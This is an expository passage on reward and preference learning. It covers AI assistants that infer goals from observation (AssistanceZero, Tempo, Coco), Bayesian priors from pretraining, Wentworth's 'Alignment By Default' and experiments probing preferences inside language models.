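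These figures probably overstate how well teaching works, because the simulated teacher knows exactly how the robot learns and can calculate what it will conclude, while people have to guess. Making the lesson simpler can help them. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let a person move objects in a scene while the robot's planned motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the edit. They show that a robot can learn preferences this way that corrections to its own movement cannot express, such as preferences about how objects are placed relative to each other. A passive robot that finds a vase on a shelf can't tell whether the owner cares about the vase, the shelf or something else.

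### The link that the designers wrote

In all these simulations, the designers wrote the rule that turns the human's goal into behaviour. Shah and colleagues chose the rooms that Alice had supposedly left behind, and their robot assumed that she was noisily rational. Wichers decided what would make the human angry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed their human's path from a formula. A robot needs a normative assumption to interpret a real person, and in these simulations that assumption is correct, or nearly correct, because the designers made it so.

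Tests with simulated humans are good at showing whether the evidence contains enough information and whether an algorithm can extract it. They also allow controls that would be hard to arrange with people, such as a neighbour whose anger has no consequences. Failures are informative too, because if a robot breaks the far-away vase even when its model of Alice is right, a better model of human psychology won't fix the problem. But success in simulation can't show that the state of a real person's rooms and the routes she takes reveal her goals in the same way.

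Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people each arrange six sets of household objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or similar space. For one fridge, they compared the results with those of two invented users who followed rules such as putting soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf. The real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next and differed from one another in more varied ways. In one example, a user puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, but would rather have it next to the bread. A robot developed with rule-following users could take the change of shelf for a mistake, or conclude that the user doesn't care where the jar goes.

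## Studies of assistants that watch real people

Researchers who test an assistant on real people can assign each participant a goal, which makes mistakes easy to count but removes much of what makes goals hard to infer. Or they can watch people pursue their own goals and ask them later whether the assistant had inferred those goals correctly, though their answers are then a kind of rating.

### Guessing a house from a few blocks

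Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each player a goal. In their version of the building game *Minecraft*, the player sees a transparent blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each correct change earns them both a point, and each wrong one loses them a point. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Identifying one house would take about 1,330 bits if all were equally likely, but some are far more likely than others because walls continue and roofs follow a pattern, so a player's first few blocks narrow the possibilities a great deal.

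A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing in this game. An assistant that can't yet guess the house places mostly wrong blocks and loses points, so it gives up building before it has learned to guess. AssistanceZero, the new algorithm, separates guessing from acting. Its network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
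- the probability of each action the player might take next
- a first proposal for the assistant's own action
- an estimate of the points still to come

The assistant then plans by tree search, as programs for chess and Go do. It tries out an action in simulation, draws a likely move for the player from its predictions, works out what the building would look like, and repeats this many times. A chess program knows the rules that decide who wins. AssistanceZero doesn't know which house earns the points, so it averages over the possible houses $\theta$:

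$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

Here $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, $s$ is the current state, $h$ is the history so far, and $h'$ is the history with the simulated step added. If the assistant gives stone an 80% probability at some empty spot, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. At 40% it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the player's next blocks show what belongs there. An assistant that knows little about the house can still dig out a foundation, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

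Training requires games in which the house is known, so that the network's guesses can be checked, and a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared them with eight models of players. Noisy rationality described people poorly, even in a game with a blueprint. A roughly noisily rational player built 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people, and predicted people's individual actions badly. A model that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built only 9% in that time, probably because its small errors piled up. The best compromise used the imitating model to guide a search for good moves, and built 26%. Assistants trained with the near-rational players did worst when paired with the other models.

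In the human study, sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. The four conditions were building alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper who couldn't see the blueprint either, and with an assistant trained roughly the way chatbots are before RLHF. This last assistant first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, and then to imitate an expert helper. The participants did not know which assistant they had. The table shows their ratings along with results from 1,000 games with a simulated player.

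| Assistant | Simulated player's block actions | Share of house the assistant built | People's rating of its helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Pretrained only | 240 | 2% | – |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 241 | 3% | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The real players also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. All the assistants could watch the player, so the differences between them come from how they had learned to use what they saw. None of them learned from ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF assistant because a rater would struggle to judge its single actions, more than half of which are just movement. The study shows that watching can be enough for useful help, but it doesn't measure how much watching adds to ratings.

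In a smaller test with a simulated player, the sequence of building moves seems to have been a much better guide for the assistant than the half-built house alone. An assistant without memory could see the current building and who had last changed each block, but not how the work had unfolded. On balance it built nothing useful, while the same assistant with memory built 25% of the house. The comparison isn't clean, because removing the memory also makes the network less capable in general.

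The players liked how the assistant learned from corrections. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' video examples, the assistant builds the stone walls one block too high. The player breaks a single block, and the assistant helps take down the rest of the row. The player is reacting to the assistant's own work, so this isn't quite passive observation, but the player didn't have to rate anything.

### Written statements with a confidence attached

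*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that watches whatever a person does on a computer and records what it infers. When the user types or clicks, the program takes screenshots, and a model that can read images transcribes them. A language model then writes statements about the user, each with a reason, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how soon it will go out of date. The program then finds earlier statements on the same subject and revises them using the new evidence.

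In one example, the program has a statement that the user sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. After the user sends such a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, the program replaces this with the statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10. The language model picks the new number itself, whereas in the rug example Bayes' rule determined how far each detour should move the robot's belief. The program receives even a thumbs-down as text, in a sentence recording that the user disliked a suggestion, and the language model has to decide how much weight to give it.

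Eighteen people let the program read their last 200 emails and judged 76% of its statements true, including every statement with the highest confidence. Five others ran it on their screens for five days and judged 79% of a sample of its statements true.

Shaikh and colleagues evaluated the confidence figures with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. The score was 0.17 for email and 0.28 for screens. They call both well calibrated because nearly all of the error came from too little confidence, but that description is generous. Stating 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the score for screens. Stating 76% every time would have scored 0.18 on the emails, and stating 79% would have scored 0.17 on the screens. The figures may still help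 to rank the statements, but an agent that used them as probabilities, as the robot did with the rug, would act on numbers that were often far from correct.

A true statement may also carry very little information. For example, one participant accepted the statement that the user values privacy and is interested in how companies use personal information. This is true of so many people that it would hardly narrow down what any of them wants. Versions of the program that couldn't look up or revise earlier statements were about as accurate as the full one, at 73% and 74%. But participants preferred the full version's statements, which won 62% of comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the other two versions.

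Most of the statements that people accepted without hesitation were facts about them, such as where they worked or what they were researching. Some were closer to goals, and these could be useful. One participant enjoyed planning trips, so the assistant built on the program offered a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of planning the whole trip. In another case, the program made the mistake that Alice's robot avoided with the toy train. It treated a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's interests, although the email would have arrived whatever the recipient wanted.

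### What people do and what matters to them

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, tried to infer long-term goals from the same kind of evidence. Their system, Tempo, starts from screenshots and groups single operations into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into *strivings*, a term from personality psychology for pursuits people keep returning to. The paper's first author had watched classical music, ordered food, looked into health monitoring for family members and followed election news. Tempo grouped most of this under managing homesickness, which it placed under keeping up ties of culture and family while living abroad.

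Tempo also asks people twelve questions at the start, because the same behavior can reflect different goals. Someone who looks up schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a place where they no longer belong. Sapkota and colleagues say that Tempo doesn't ask people to state their goals, but six of the questions are about what matters most to them, or worries them most, in areas such as work, relationships and health. Tempo's evidence about goals therefore doesn't come from observation alone.

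Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated its conclusions from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They also rated two simpler versions that ran on the same screenshots. The first two rows of the table cover single statements, and the third covers the whole set.

| Average agreement | Screenshots only | With the four levels | With the four levels and the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
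| This is something I do or try to do | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| This currently matters to me | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| The set reflects what matters to me, not just what I happen to do | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

In the simplest version, participants agreed with individual statements but were neutral on whether the whole set reflected what mattered to them. One participant complained that too many statements described activities unrelated to any goal, such as using a terminal or watching YouTube. Organising the evidence in levels significantly improved ratings of the whole set, but the average stayed below +1. The opening questions significantly improved ratings of individual statements. With only fourteen participants, small differences within a row mean little.

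The participants then edited the results. Sapkota and colleagues describe the objections but don't count each kind of correction. Many of the objections were that Tempo had attributed a purpose to something routine. Tempo wrongly inferred that one person was moving into a career as a software engineer. Another person thought the answers to the opening questions had led Tempo to give mundane actions too much meaning. When the first author read messages about ethics paperwork and the logistics of a paper, Tempo interpreted this as an effort to build social capital among fellow researchers. Tempo also sometimes linked unrelated activities because they looked alike or happened at about the same time.

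These errors are to be expected, because no amount of behaviour can identify a person's planner. Someone can have the same windows open whether she is pursuing a duty or an ambition. Tempo therefore gives what the person says priority over the observed evidence. When she edits a statement, Tempo keeps it exactly as written, and later rounds of inference may not change it. This is a normative assumption, like trusting the smoker's ratings over her habits.

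But people can't always judge their own goals reliably either. One participant could tell that a goal was wrong but didn't know the right one, and wanted the system to suggest alternatives. Another said that Tempo had found goals so far in the background that the participant never thought about them. Several accepted statements without looking at the evidence because they found them validating, and Sapkota and colleagues point to people's well-known tendency to see themselves in vague descriptions of character. Participants therefore probably missed some of Tempo's mistakes.

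Being watched also changed how some participants behaved. One worked harder than usual that week, another held back from distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. Sapkota and colleagues warn that the result may describe who someone aspires to be rather than who they are. This may be partly useful for an agent meant to learn goals rather than habits, because someone who puts her phone away when observed reveals something about what she would like to do, or at least how she would like to appear. The effect faded over the week for a few participants, and one forgot that the system was running.

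### Learning when to offer help

An assistant that watches all day also has to decide when to speak up. Shaikh and colleagues use a rule from earlier work on user interfaces. Let $P$ be the probability that the user would find a suggestion useful, $B$ the benefit if so, $C_{FP}$ the cost of an unwanted interruption and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a chance to help. Interrupting is then better than silence when

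$$P > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

Suppose a wanted suggestion is worth 3, an unwanted one −2 and a missed chance to help −1. The assistant should then speak up when $P$, the probability that the user wants the suggestion, is above one third. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability and all three values from its statements about the user. So many suggestions passed the test that the researchers had to limit the assistant to one a minute. The five people who tried it rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent.

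*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, Coco, that learns from the user's reactions when to offer help. Coco watches the screen, keeps a memory of what it has seen, and decides whether help would be welcome now. It treats an offer as right if the user accepts it and wrong if the user dismisses it or lets it disappear. It then either adjusts its own weights or adds to a list of written rules about the user. Observation therefore gives Coco the context for each decision, while the label it learns from comes from the user's reaction.

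To test this on a large scale, Shao and colleagues took recordings of 108 computer sessions and had a language model play four users with different tastes. One liked to hand over repetitive work, for example, while another preferred to learn by doing and wanted help only when stuck. They measured success with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts welcome offers, $FP$ unwelcome ones and $FN$ missed chances. Averaged over the four users, the score rose from between 0.12 and 0.19, depending on the model, to between 0.35 and 0.48.

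The unadapted models judged the same test screenshots, so this gain doesn't measure what watching adds to evaluation. It measures what evaluation adds to watching. Shao and colleagues also tested Coco without its memory of earlier activity, which comes closer to the opposite comparison. These are the results for the version that learns written rules:

| Model | Not adapted | Adapted, without memory | Adapted, with memory |
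|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The labels made the larger difference in every case, and a longer observation record added a further 0.02 to 0.09. Even the version without memory saw recent screenshots, because an assistant that saw nothing could hardly time an offer.

The labels in this test were also richer than a real user's reactions. Coco learned from the correct answer for every training example, including those where it had stayed silent, and the version in the table also saw the reason for each answer. Models that were instead given the description used to generate the simulated user's answers did worse, scoring between 0.27 and 0.39, apparently because a description of someone's tastes leaves many particular cases open.

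The unadapted models hardly ever offered help, so the size of the gain needs careful interpretation. On these test examples, an assistant that always offered help would have an F1 of 0.44, but only 35% of its decisions would be right, averaged over the four users. The best adapted version of Qwen-3.5-9B was right 78% of the time. An assistant that always helped the one user who usually wants it and never helped the other three would be right 81% of the time, but with an F1 of only 0.22. Coco does better than either rule on the two measures together. Even so, a good part of what it learned may have been how often each user wants help, which is much easier to learn than when they want it.

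### How rejected offers can teach silence

Real users react only to offers they receive. Suppose someone would welcome help at ten moments in a day, and the assistant makes twenty offers, of which five are welcome. Its record shows five successes and fifteen failures, but omits the other five moments when it should have offered help. If it learns to make fewer offers, its recorded failures fall, and if it stops altogether, they disappear. Making fewer offers also leaves it with fewer reactions to learn from, so it may never find out that it is offering too little help.

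Shao and colleagues counter this by having the same model that watches the screen periodically search the recorded observations for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to another AI tool. The model has to cite at least three separate observations. It then finds the earliest moment when the need was already apparent and Coco had stayed silent, and marks the decision to stay silent as a mistake.

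Here observation supplies the labels as well as the situations, but the labels depend on an assumption about what people want. Someone who repeats the same operation twenty times may be bored and grateful for help, or may be practising, like a pianist playing scales. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds possible chances to help, not confirmed preferences. They rely on the user's reactions to later offers of help to correct the method's guesses. This should work as long as a wrong guess leads to an offer the user can refuse.

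Ten people then used Coco for a week in their ordinary work. Shao and colleagues counted a thumbs-up as a welcome offer, a thumbs-down or a dismissal as an unwelcome one, and a direct request for help while Coco was silent as a missed chance. By this measure, average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten received no suggestion they found helpful, but by the end all six had received some.

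The study had no control group, so the rise can't all be credited to Coco's learning. The score also depends on whether people bother to ask for help. With two welcome offers, four unwelcome ones and four requests, it is 0.33. If the user stops making requests, it rises to 0.5 even though Coco's timing hasn't improved. People may also adapt to the assistant. Coco once suggested quiz questions to a participant who was studying new material. She took up the habit and Coco became better at fitting in with it, so its predictions improved partly because its own suggestion had changed what she wanted.

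One of the researchers used Coco for a week, which gives the clearest view of what it learned. By the second day it had learned a crude rule to offer help whenever the word "TODO" was on the screen. By the fifth day it had learned to help when the user was filling in a TODO but not when the user was only reading through the document. By the seventh it had also learned not to offer help when the user was working in material that had already been checked. Each refinement needed both the user's reactions, which showed that some offers were unwelcome, and the screen, which showed what was different about those moments.

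### The privacy cost

A program that records everything on a screen will record passwords, medical letters and other people's messages. The three systems protect this data in different ways. Shaikh and colleagues ran their models on servers that only the research team could use. Sapkota and colleagues sent screenshots to Google's cloud after a program on the user's computer had deleted any that contained things like card numbers. Coco comes closest to keeping all the data local, since the part that watches and learns runs on a single graphics card. But the part that carries out tasks uses larger models in the cloud, which can receive what Coco has stored about the user.

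What counts as private depends on the person, so the program of Shaikh and colleagues filters information using its own statements about the user. It identifies what kind of information is on the screen, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and then estimates whether the user would normally share it. In the email study, participants still marked 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy. One participant was surprised to see friends named, and those friends had never agreed to take part. In the screen study, the filter let sensitive topics through because a participant had discussed them with other people. She thought the standard should be stricter than her own behaviour implied, so the gap between habits and aims affects this filter too.

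An assistant's conclusions about a person can be more sensitive than the recordings behind them. Sapkota and colleagues point out that a screenshot shows one moment, while Tempo's output describes a person's goals in every part of life, and they recommend guarding it like a password. An attacker could also deliberately make a profile inaccurate, since a phishing email accidentally changed one user's profile.

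Privacy controls also affect what an agent can learn. Tempo's users could pause it or exclude any application, and its filters blocked sensitive pages such as banking sites. Its conclusions were skewed towards work, although participants said that relationships, health and life away from the computer were central to their goals. Most of that imbalance probably comes from how people use their computers, but excluding the most personal material would, if anything, increase it. Sapkota and colleagues did not measure what the filters removed.

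An assistant can also be personalised without watching its user. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on the simulated daily lives of 1,000 invented people to teach it something about how tastes differ before real people used it. It then adapted to each user on their own device through simple feedback, without a log of what they did. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their trust in it grew over several sessions. The baselines that Xuan and colleagues name do not include an assistant that had watched the user's screen, so the study can't show how much personalisation, if any, participants lost by keeping their screens private.

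## Pretraining as prior knowledge of what people want

Xuan and colleagues had their assistant learn from a thousand invented people before it worked with a real one. Pretraining gives a language model similar but much broader prior knowledge. For example, a story might describe a boy who breaks his grandmother's vase and then hears her key in the door. A model will predict the next sentence better if it has learned that people mind losing things they love, and that the boy may therefore hide the pieces. The story needs no labels, because the prediction can be checked against the next sentence. A model can learn similar things from video, since people walk around vases and try to catch them when they wobble.

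In Wichers's grid world, an agent learned to recognise a neighbour's anger only when that anger left it with fewer apples. People also write about disappointments that harm nobody else, so a model trained to predict their writing does so better if it represents those disappointments too.

A model's *pretraining prior* is the set of expectations it has about what people want before it receives any ratings. If the model already has the concept that explains the ratings, the ratings only have to single out that concept.

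### The same five ratings under two priors

Suppose the owner is clearing out her house, and the robot has to learn which of ten objects she wants to keep. She could want to keep any combination, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidate rules. The robot puts five objects in the charity box, and she gives a thumbs-down for each one she wants back.

| Object | Her rating | Gift? | Fragile? | Expensive? | Used daily? |
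|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal vase | Keep | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wine glass | Give away | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scarf | Keep | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Silver tray | Give away | No | No | Yes | No |
| Paperback | Keep | Yes | No | No | No |

A robot with a flat prior considers all 1,024 rules equally likely. The five ratings leave 32 of them. The next object is a chipped mug from her sister. She would want it under 16 of the remaining rules, so the robot gives a 50% probability that she wants it, the same as before the ratings.

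A second robot has an informed prior. It divides half of its belief equally among four familiar rules (she keeps gifts, fragile things, expensive things or things she uses daily) and spreads the other half evenly over all 1,024. Of the four familiar rules, only the one about gifts fits the ratings. The probability that she wants the mug is now

$$\frac{0.125 + 0.5 \times 16/1024}{0.125 + 0.5 \times 32/1024} \approx 0.94.$$

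With a hundred objects instead of ten, the second robot would still be at 94%, while the first would need a rating for every object.

The second robot can also be confidently wrong. If the owner keeps only presents from relatives, and all three gifts so far came from relatives, the robot is 94% sure that she wants a mug her bank gave her. When she gets rid of it, the robot rules out the rule about gifts. Only the evenly spread rules remain, so the robot is back at 50% for the other four objects. An informed prior helps only if it includes the right concept or something close to it.

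### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth asks whether this kind of prior could be enough to give an AI roughly the right goals without any special technique. He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation predicts everything they do, so it must contain their values in some form, just as their bodies do. But a designer who wanted a machine to pursue those values would not know which molecules to look at. He argues that any model that predicts people well enough contains their values, and that the hard part is *pointing* to them.

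A molecular simulation of a forest has no component for "tree", yet many neural networks trained on prediction have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information that matters at a distance. The exact position of each cell makes no difference to someone across the field, so a network with limited capacity benefits from keeping the summary and discarding such details. "Human" is probably a natural abstraction too, and a person's values may be part of that summary, as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. In 2020 Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

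In a later discussion, Wentworth narrowed this claim to the *things* people care about and raised his probability to at least 85%. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, partly because they differ so much between cultures.

Ratings then have to pick out human values. They are always an imperfect proxy for what people want, and a network that fits them perfectly will learn the imperfections too. Wentworth suggested that noisy ratings might avoid this problem. A network with access to the predictive model could score well by using the concept of human values already in that model, and might never learn to score better by modelling how the ratings were made. The ratings would have to be good enough to pick out values but too poor to reveal the process behind them, and Wentworth warned that it might be impossible to meet both conditions.

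Suppose the owner rates rooms for tidiness but judges them from the doorway. The robot has two concepts, "tidy" and "looks tidy from the door", and starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first. Most rooms fit both, but where they disagree, her rating follows the second. If the robot assumes that one rating in ten is careless, each disagreement shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards "looks tidy". The first brings the odds for "tidy" down to about 2 to 1, and the second leaves them at about 4 to 1 for "looks tidy". If the concepts disagree on one room in twenty, the robot will come to favour "looks tidy" after about forty ratings. By then, it needs to have seen enough to rule out unrelated concepts, such as a liking for quiet rooms.

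Commenters on the essay objected that a good predictor will also have a concept of what people *say* they value, or several such concepts for different groups. If the ratings depend on what people say, one of these concepts will probably fit the ratings better than people's real values do. Wentworth agreed, and said this was basically why the essay's estimate of success was low. The essay gives a 10–20% chance that the ratings lead to the right concept if a simple embedding exists, about 10% for the whole path in the short term, and maybe half that in the long term. These were one person's judgements in 2020 and were not based on measurements.

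Wentworth also considered that researchers might not need the window if they could find the embedding of values by examining the network directly, because they could then point to it themselves.

### Finding preferences with a few hundred labels

A model can know what people want without acting on it. The boy in the story knows that his grandmother loved the vase. Experimenters measure knowledge by testing whether a model can identify the right preference, for example by asking it which of two replies a person chose. They measure action by checking whether the model's own behaviour serves that preference. A high knowledge score shows that the concept is available to the model, but not that training will make the model pursue it.

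When Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons in 2017, their networks started from scratch and had to build every concept they used. By 2022, developers were starting from pretrained language models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a rough formula for how often such a reward model predicts which reply people found more helpful:

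$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\times 10^4}.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, a model with a hundred billion parameters gets 72% right after 80,000 comparisons and 68.5% after 8,000. This accuracy is a measure of knowledge, and it falls surprisingly little when nine tenths of the labels are removed.

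Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, looked for preferences inside language models, much as Wentworth had imagined. They ran preferred and rejected replies through the models, recorded the activations, and trained a *linear probe* on 500 labelled pairs. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can find a preference only if the network already represents it in a simple form. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred reply in three collections of comparisons, using small and larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

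| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the small model (0.6 billion parameters) | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Linear probe inside the small model | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Asking the larger model (14 billion) | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The small model's answers are no better than guesses, although its activations contain usable information about the preference. The larger model's answers also reflect such information on two of the three collections. Memorised labels probably don't explain these results, since a probe on Meta's Llama 2 reached 78.3% on Nectar, which was released four months after the model.

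The result of about 60% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices between two replies, is weaker than Galatolo and Beloucif suggest. They consider it close to the limit because annotators agreed with one another only about 63% of the time, but a model can match annotators more often than they match one another. If each annotator follows a shared standard 75% of the time and errs independently, two annotators agree in $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or about 63%, of cases, while a model that knew the standard would match any one of them 75% of the time. The formula from 2022 already gives 72% on the helpfulness data.

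More labels do not seem to help a linear probe much. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, used 32,000 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF on a different model and reached 61.5% accuracy. An earlier version had reported 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for a more complex network, but Kirin withdrew both figures. The probe's test had reused its training pairs. The network had mostly learned to favour the first reply, which was always the preferred one in the test, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2% when the order was reversed.

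To train the model to act on this knowledge, Galatolo and Beloucif used the probe to label up to 50,000 further pairs and trained the model on those labels. They report that this consistently beat training on the 500 original labels alone, and in most settings was competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many real labels. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model judged which replies were better. Its judgments on HH-RLHF are doubtful, because the newer Qwen model of the same size matched the annotators' choices less than half the time.

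In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) tested a simple form of action, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 replies. They trained it on 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, either by adjusting all eight billion parameters of a Llama model or by adding a small network on top of its unchanged activations. The chosen replies scored 1.49 with the first method and 1.43 with the second. On summaries of Reddit posts, the small network did slightly better, 0.78 against 0.69. So training on the labels hardly needed to change what the Llama model already represented. The scores came from another reward model, though, so they only measure agreement with that model.

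*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses ratings to choose among concepts. It describes each user's taste as a weighted mixture of a few base reward functions and sets the weights using 40 ratings from that user. Using more than six base functions did little to improve predictions of the user's choices. The base functions came from other people's ratings, so this head start comes partly from evaluation and partly from passive observation.

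Later training can also damage the prior. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. The average activations for preferred and rejected replies differed clearly in a pretrained Llama model, but much or all of this difference was gone in the version Meta had tuned as an assistant. A model that has learned one group's preferences may therefore be a worse starting point for learning another's.

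### Votes on other people's answers

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models an extra round of observation before training them on ratings. They trained Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters to predict the votes that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave one another's answers, using about 15 million pairs of answers, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary comparisons. The votes count as observation because they evaluate other people's answers, not the model's behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points training on the votes added to the largest model's accuracy.

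| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct program | +8.3 | +4.4 | +0.1 |
| Spotting polished but wrong answers | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Predicting which reply users preferred | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

We would expect this pattern from a prior, which matters most when there are few ratings. The pattern is weakest in the last row, the only one about taste. Before the fine-tuning, training on more votes did not improve predictions of taste at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because people want different things. Some of the tests also favoured long replies, while the models learned to give length less weight as they trained on more votes.

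Votes on mathematics alone were about as useful for training as votes from the whole site. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from the mathematics board predicted general users' preferences with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on all subjects. Votes on mathematics can teach a model little about what people like in a recipe or a letter, so the model was probably relying on a general concept of a good answer that it already had.

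All these tests measure knowledge. They varied the size of the model and the number of votes but not the amount of pretraining text, so they don't isolate how much of the benefit comes from pretraining.

### When the prior outlasts the ratings

A single rating removed a wrong concept in the charity-box example, but real networks can be much harder to correct. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained models already differed in the same way before anyone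 had given them ratings.

Christian and colleagues then trained two reward models, one on each base model, using the same comparisons. The gap between them narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In experiments with other data, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Another pair still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that pair's training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

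Few of the comparisons are likely to have involved love or freedom, which may be why they corrected so little. The experiment shows that a reward model's output depends partly on the base model the developer started from, even when the same people give the ratings. It doesn't measure accurate knowledge or action, because the question has no right answer.

### Reading a reward out of a predictor

If pretraining teaches a model so much about what people want, developers may be able to skip human ratings. Learning rewards from human behaviour is still uncommon for language models, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes, although such data is easier to collect than comparisons. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that every language model has already learned rewards this way.

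Their proof rests on a resemblance between two formulas. A language model gives each possible next token $a$ a score $f(s,a)$, where $s$ is the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp f(s,a')}.$$

This is the formula for noisy rationality, with the reliability setting at 1. Training the model to predict text therefore finds the scores under which a noisily rational writer would most probably have written that text, which is also what one standard form of IRL does. Each score stands for the long-run value of a token. Subtracting the value of the situation that the token leads to leaves the reward for the token itself. When these rewards are added up over a whole reply, the values cancel, and what remains is

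$$R(\text{reply}) = \log \pi(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) + \text{a constant for that prompt}.$$

The reward of a reply is thus the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it. This is very close to Rawat and Rust's trivial solution for the owner who usually turns left at the foot of the stairs. It has the same weakness, since whatever is common in the training text counts as wanted, including clichés and popular mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even complete knowledge of the writers' behaviour could not determine their true reward.

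They prove instead that the method can predict preferences between two replies, provided the text came from noisily rational writers who shared one reward function. The predicted probability of preferring one reply is off by at most $H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the length of the replies in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. With replies of 100 tokens and an error of 0.01, the prediction could still be off by as much as 50 percentage points under this bound.

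In practice the method did better than this suggests. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two replies, it averaged 70.2%, while the best of four reward models trained on preference data averaged 70.1%. Other ways of using the same language model as a judge scored between 44.2% and 64.6%. But on the test's hard cases, the method scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Li and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that text prediction alone would have been enough.

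Prompts can make this reward reflect the preferences of particular people. It picked the preferred reply in 76.9% of academic cases when the prompt described academic readers, but in only 30.4% of the same cases when the prompt was about entertainment. The model seems to have learned several sets of preferences, and a prompt can select one of them, as five ratings did in the charity-box example.

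These are all tests of knowledge, not action. Li and colleagues did use the reward to train a mathematics model, and its average score on five sets of problems rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. That is a real improvement in behaviour, but everyone wants the same thing from these problems, a correct answer. They also warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify biases from its training data.

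### Three demonstrations without ratings

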